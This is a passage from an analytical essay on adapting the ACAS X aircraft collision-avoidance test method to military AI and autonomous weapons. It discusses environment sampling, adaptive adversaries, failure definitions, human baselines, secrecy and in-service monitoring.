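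A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), suggests a reason for caution about the precedent. It distinguishes machine learning from "procedural AI", in which people design the procedure the computer follows. The department considers procedural AI ordinary software that needs no special test methods. ACAS X seems closer to procedural AI, because a computer calculated its table from a model and penalties that engineers specified, without training on examples.

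Machine-learning systems are harder to test than the ACAS X table. The Department of Defense notes that their outputs can be unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input, and that some models have billions of parameters. It concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Engineers could compare the ACAS X table with a mathematical proof at every grid point, but they cannot list every image that a targeting camera might record.

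The military needs better ways to test AI. A National Academies committee found in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the Department of the Air Force (DAF) had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls for rigorous testing and cites the use of basic autonomy to guide drones in Ukraine. Jack Shanahan, the Defense Department's first AI chief, thinks the department is poorly prepared to test AI, according to *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

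### The argument for transfer

The argument for copying the ACAS X method starts with the conditions that made it work. Developers could measure the traffic the system would meet. They agreed on a failure event, the near mid-air collision (NMAC), and had an existing system to outperform. People outside the design team reviewed the results. Once the system is in service, aircraft automatically report its advisories, so analysts can look for faults the simulations missed.

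Under these conditions, engineers could settle many disagreements about the design. If two of them disagreed about a penalty, they could run both versions on the same encounters and count the NMACs and alerts. A military program that created the same conditions could measure how often a system fails instead of arguing about whether it is trustworthy.

Some military systems do not meet all the conditions. A reconnaissance drone that crosses civil airspace on its way to a mission needs to avoid other aircraft, but an autonomous weapon that searches an area and chooses what to attack has a different task and opponents who want it to fail.

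### Sampling the environment

The drone's environment is mostly ordinary air traffic, which radar can record, but there are gaps where surveillance is poor. The Navy paid for Lincoln Laboratory's model of encounters over the oceans. In *Due Regard Encounter Model Version 1.0*, Griffith, Edwards and colleagues (2013) list several kinds of ocean encounter that the model does not cover, including those with aircraft that have no transponder. They advise engineers who need such encounters to use their best assumptions and borrow data from similar models.

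Griffith and colleagues checked their sparse position data before relying on it. They built one model from that data and another from radar data for the same part of the Atlantic, and found the two models statistically similar. A military team with sparse data could run the same check if it also had good records for one of the areas the data covers.

A weapon's environment is much harder to sample. It includes the enemy's vehicles, civilians, weather, damaged buildings and decoys, and a future war may resemble none of the recorded ones. The National Academies committee is certain that AI models in service will be used in conditions missing from their training data. Its example is a model that mislabels an object absent from that data, an error that could affect a decision about what to attack.

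A well-tested weapon could perform very differently in another place. Suppose its software correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. In an area with 1,000 military and 9,000 civilian vehicles, it would flag 950 military vehicles and 90 civilian ones, so about 9% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. If only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, about 91% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. A risk ratio similarly depends on the encounter model, but air traffic changes more slowly than a battlefield.

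Engineers could divide the environment into a part they can measure and a part they must assume, as Kuchar did for Global Hawk. For example, they might record civilian road traffic in a region and combine it with several assumptions about how enemy vehicles move. They would then report a failure rate for each assumption instead of a single figure.

Kuchar also proposed judging each altitude layer separately, to avoid debatable assumptions about how often encounters would occur in each. Testers of a weapon could similarly report separate results for cities and deserts, or for day and night. A commander could then see in which conditions the weapon had performed badly, even if nobody could predict how often it would operate in them.

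Exercises and synthetic data can fill some of the remaining gaps. The National Academies committee recommends investing in synthetic data and detailed digital models of equipment, especially for situations that are hard to record. However, soldiers in an exercise follow safety rules and usually use their own side's equipment. Synthetic data reflects what its designers expect, so it may leave out the same surprises as the original data.

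### Opponents who adapt

Most pilots want to avoid a collision as much as the drone's operator does, and they do not study the ACAS Xu tables to find a maneuver that defeats them. The system also has some protection against false information. Katz and colleagues explain that it can use an aircraft's broadcast position for collision avoidance only after the aircraft answers a transponder interrogation.

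A military drone may also meet a hostile fighter that flies close on purpose. The fighter's pilot could learn how the drone responds and use its avoidance maneuvers to force it off course. Civil encounter models do not include this behavior, so the risk ratio for civil airspace would be of little use in judging the risk in such an encounter.

This problem is central for a weapon. An average failure rate is reliable only if difficult situations occur about as often as they did in the data, and an enemy who discovers a weakness can make those situations common. The table below gives an example with invented numbers.

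| Situation | Share of recorded cases | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.1% |
| Difficult | 9% | 1% |
| Very difficult | 1% | 30% |

The average failure rate is 0.48%. If the enemy can create the very difficult situation every time, the rate rises to 30%, even though the weapon has not changed. Importance sampling does not solve this, because it reweights the results to match each situation's share of the recorded data, and those shares no longer hold when the enemy changes how often each situation occurs.

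Engineers can instead calculate a bound. Let pᵢ be the recorded share of situation i, fᵢ its failure rate, and ε the largest share of cases that the enemy can control. The failure rate is then at most

(1 − ε) Σ pᵢ fᵢ + ε max fᵢ

If the enemy controls at most 10% of cases, the bound in this example is 0.9 × 0.48% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.4%. The formula assumes that the remaining cases keep their recorded proportions and that the listed situations include the worst one.

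The proofs that treat an ACAS X encounter as a game apply this idea more strictly by allowing any intruder maneuver within set limits. This works for aircraft because engineers know roughly how hard an aircraft can turn or accelerate. Limits on deception are much harder to set, since an enemy might use camouflage, move equipment next to civilian buildings, or interfere with the weapon's sensors. If a proof allowed for all of this, its bound may be so high that no weapon could meet a useful limit.

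The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) describes another danger, which is that a model could perform worse after an update if an opponent has corrupted the data developers use to improve it. ACAS X is less exposed to this kind of attack because it does not learn from its service records. To update it, engineers have to change its model or penalties and run the simulations again.

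Another reply is to have people play the enemy in tests. In a program that ended in April 2026, the US Air Force used AI to direct an X-62 test aircraft as it intercepted crewed jets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Pilots in tests like these could try new tactics after each flight. Their successes would reveal weaknesses in the software, as the searches for failures in ACAS X did, but not how often or how quickly a real enemy would find them.

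### What counts as a failure

A simulator needs only the positions of two aircraft to determine whether an NMAC has occurred. NMACs cover most of the danger in the early Triton flights over the ocean. The aircraft carries nobody and few people are below it, so Lutz and colleagues identify collisions with other aircraft as the main safety risk. NMACs cover less of the danger over land, where the drone could also fall on someone.

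A weapon can fail by attacking a civilian, a friendly soldier or a fighter who is trying to surrender. It can also fail by not attacking a real threat, or by attacking a legitimate target in a way that kills too many people nearby. Testers cannot tell which of these has happened from positions alone. They may also need to know who was present and what the commander intended, and experts may disagree even with all the facts.

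The Department of Defense warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often subjective, inconsistent or impossible to test. It adds that removing human control moves responsibility for safety from the user toward the designer, developer and tester. For a weapon, the people who choose how to measure failure therefore make part of the decision that a soldier would otherwise have made in the field.

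The best answer is to define narrower failures, such as a weapon leaving its assigned area, attacking a building on a protected list, or continuing after an order to stop. A computer can count these events almost as easily as near mid-air collisions (NMACs), and like NMACs, they would stand in for more serious harm.

Narrow measures could still give false confidence. A weapon might stay in its area and stop whenever ordered, yet attack a bus after misidentifying it as a truck full of soldiers. Testers would need evidence that weapons with fewer of the countable failures also make fewer serious mistakes of other kinds. They could not assume this link without testing it, whereas for aircraft, geometry provides much of the link between near misses and collisions.

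### Finding a baseline

Civil regulators gave the Air Force a safety baseline for Global Hawk. The FAA permit that Kuchar quotes required a level of safety at least equal to that of a chase aircraft whenever the drone flew outside restricted areas. The designers of ACAS Xu could later compare it with TCAS II and NASA's DAIDALUS.

The choice of baseline determines what analysts have to measure. Kuchar uses the term "critical encounter" for one in which only TCAS or luck can prevent an NMAC. How often these occur does not affect a risk ratio for the same drone with and without TCAS, but it does affect a comparison between a drone and a crewed aircraft:

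relative risk = [P(NMAC | CE) × P(CE)] for the drone / [P(NMAC | CE) × P(CE)] for the crewed aircraft

CE stands for critical encounter. A drone that handled these encounters twice as badly as a crewed aircraft, but had one tenth as many, would have a fifth of the crewed aircraft's risk.

The danger of collision exists whether or not an aircraft carries ACAS Xu, so turning the system off gives a sensible baseline. A weapon almost always needs the harder comparison, because a weapon that is absent strikes no civilians. The ratio's denominator would be zero, making the ratio meaningless. The natural alternative is to compare the weapon with people doing the same job.

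A comparison of autonomous weapons with human crews has to include how often each would attack. Suppose the software makes a serious mistake in 1% of attacks and human crews do so in 2%. If commanders order five times as many attacks because the autonomous weapon is cheap and puts no crew at risk, there would be 2.5 times as many serious mistakes. The software would make fewer mistakes than the crews in a test that gave both the same cases, but introducing it would cause more harm.

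Testers also need to know how well people perform. The Department of Defense includes human performance standards among its methods, and ASSURE's study of student pilots shows how researchers can measure human performance in collision avoidance. Testers could put experienced crews in the same simulated situations as the software and use the crews' decisions as a baseline, although people may act differently when they are tired, frightened or short of time.

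Developers could also run the software alongside human crews without letting it control anything. The National Academies committee describes a version of this in autonomous driving, where some systems selectively record cases where the software and the driver disagree. A military team could examine each disagreement to judge whether the software or the crew was right. Often it won't be able to tell, because nobody may ever learn what was inside a vehicle that the crew decided not to attack.

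### Open review and secret weapons

A military drone in civil airspace can benefit from the civil review process, because its manufacturer can build equipment to the published ACAS Xu standard. Katz and colleagues write that people outside the design team often evaluate a collision avoidance system and discuss their results with the committee.

Such openness is dangerous for a weapon. An opponent with a copy of its software could run a failure search like the one researchers ran on ACAS X, then train troops to create the situations in which the weapon fails. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the software and its worst test results secret.

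Independent reviewers with security clearances can replace part of the open process. The Department of Defense wrote its autonomy guidebook mainly for independent government test teams. A second laboratory could also build its own simulation, which might reveal a mistaken assumption the developers made in both design and testing.

Secrecy would still exclude many of the people at risk from the review. Pilots' unions helped write the standards for ACAS X, which protects the aircraft their members fly. Civilians in a future war zone have no comparable role in approving a weapon. Reviewers could try to represent these civilians' interests, but the civilians could not check the evidence or challenge the chosen failure measure themselves.

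### Frequent updates and monitoring in service

Each published version of ACAS Xu stays the same until a committee approves a revision. The millions of simulated encounters therefore test the same system that aircraft will carry. Military AI may change much more often. Most current models do not learn by themselves in the field, according to the National Academies committee, but developers may retrain them as conditions change, and an update can significantly alter their performance.

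A fixed set of test cases is a partial solution. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same cases and look for new failures, as they did for TCAS 7.1. This takes little enough effort to repeat after every update. But if developers keep adjusting the software to pass the same cases, the results will gradually overstate how well it performs. They would need to hold back some cases and replace them regularly.

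A drone using ACAS Xu is also easier to monitor than an autonomous weapon, because ACAS Xu broadcasts its advisories. A weapon that broadcast its decisions could reveal its position, so it would have to store its records or send them over a protected link. The National Academies committee warns, however, that forward units may lack fast connections during a conflict.

Stored records would help if the weapon or its launcher returned. They would be less useful for a weapon that destroys itself in the attack, unless it transmitted its sensor data first. Analysts would also need to find out what the weapon had hit. Radar usually shows how close the aircraft came after an ACAS Xu advisory, but reliable information about the victims of an attack may arrive months later or never.

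Delays matter because monitoring is supposed to find faults before they cause many accidents. People in civil aviation knew about the late-reversal fault in TCAS for years before a corrected version appeared. An army could use thousands of copies of a weapon in a few weeks, all with the same fault.

### Parts of a weapon that the method fits

A military program could apply the ACAS X method to some of a weapon's functions, even if not to target selection. Both Defense Department guidebooks cover runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors a complex one and takes control if the complex one approaches a safety limit. The simpler program might keep an aircraft inside an assigned area or away from the ground. Engineers can define the simpler program's failures precisely and sometimes prove that it works under stated assumptions.

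The method is promising for preventing collisions between friendly aircraft. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones that will take direction from crewed fighters. The drones and fighters are all meant to avoid each other, and whether they came too close can be determined from their positions. Human pilots flying the same maneuvers would provide a baseline, and training flights would supply data before any war.

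The existing models and tables would still need major changes. Fighters often fly close together on purpose, so a normal formation could count as a failure under the usual NMAC volume. Lincoln Laboratory left formation flights out of its 2008 model of civil traffic. Developers of a system for combat drones would have to collect examples of these flights, choose a smaller collision volume, and test whether avoidance maneuvers expose an aircraft to enemy fire.
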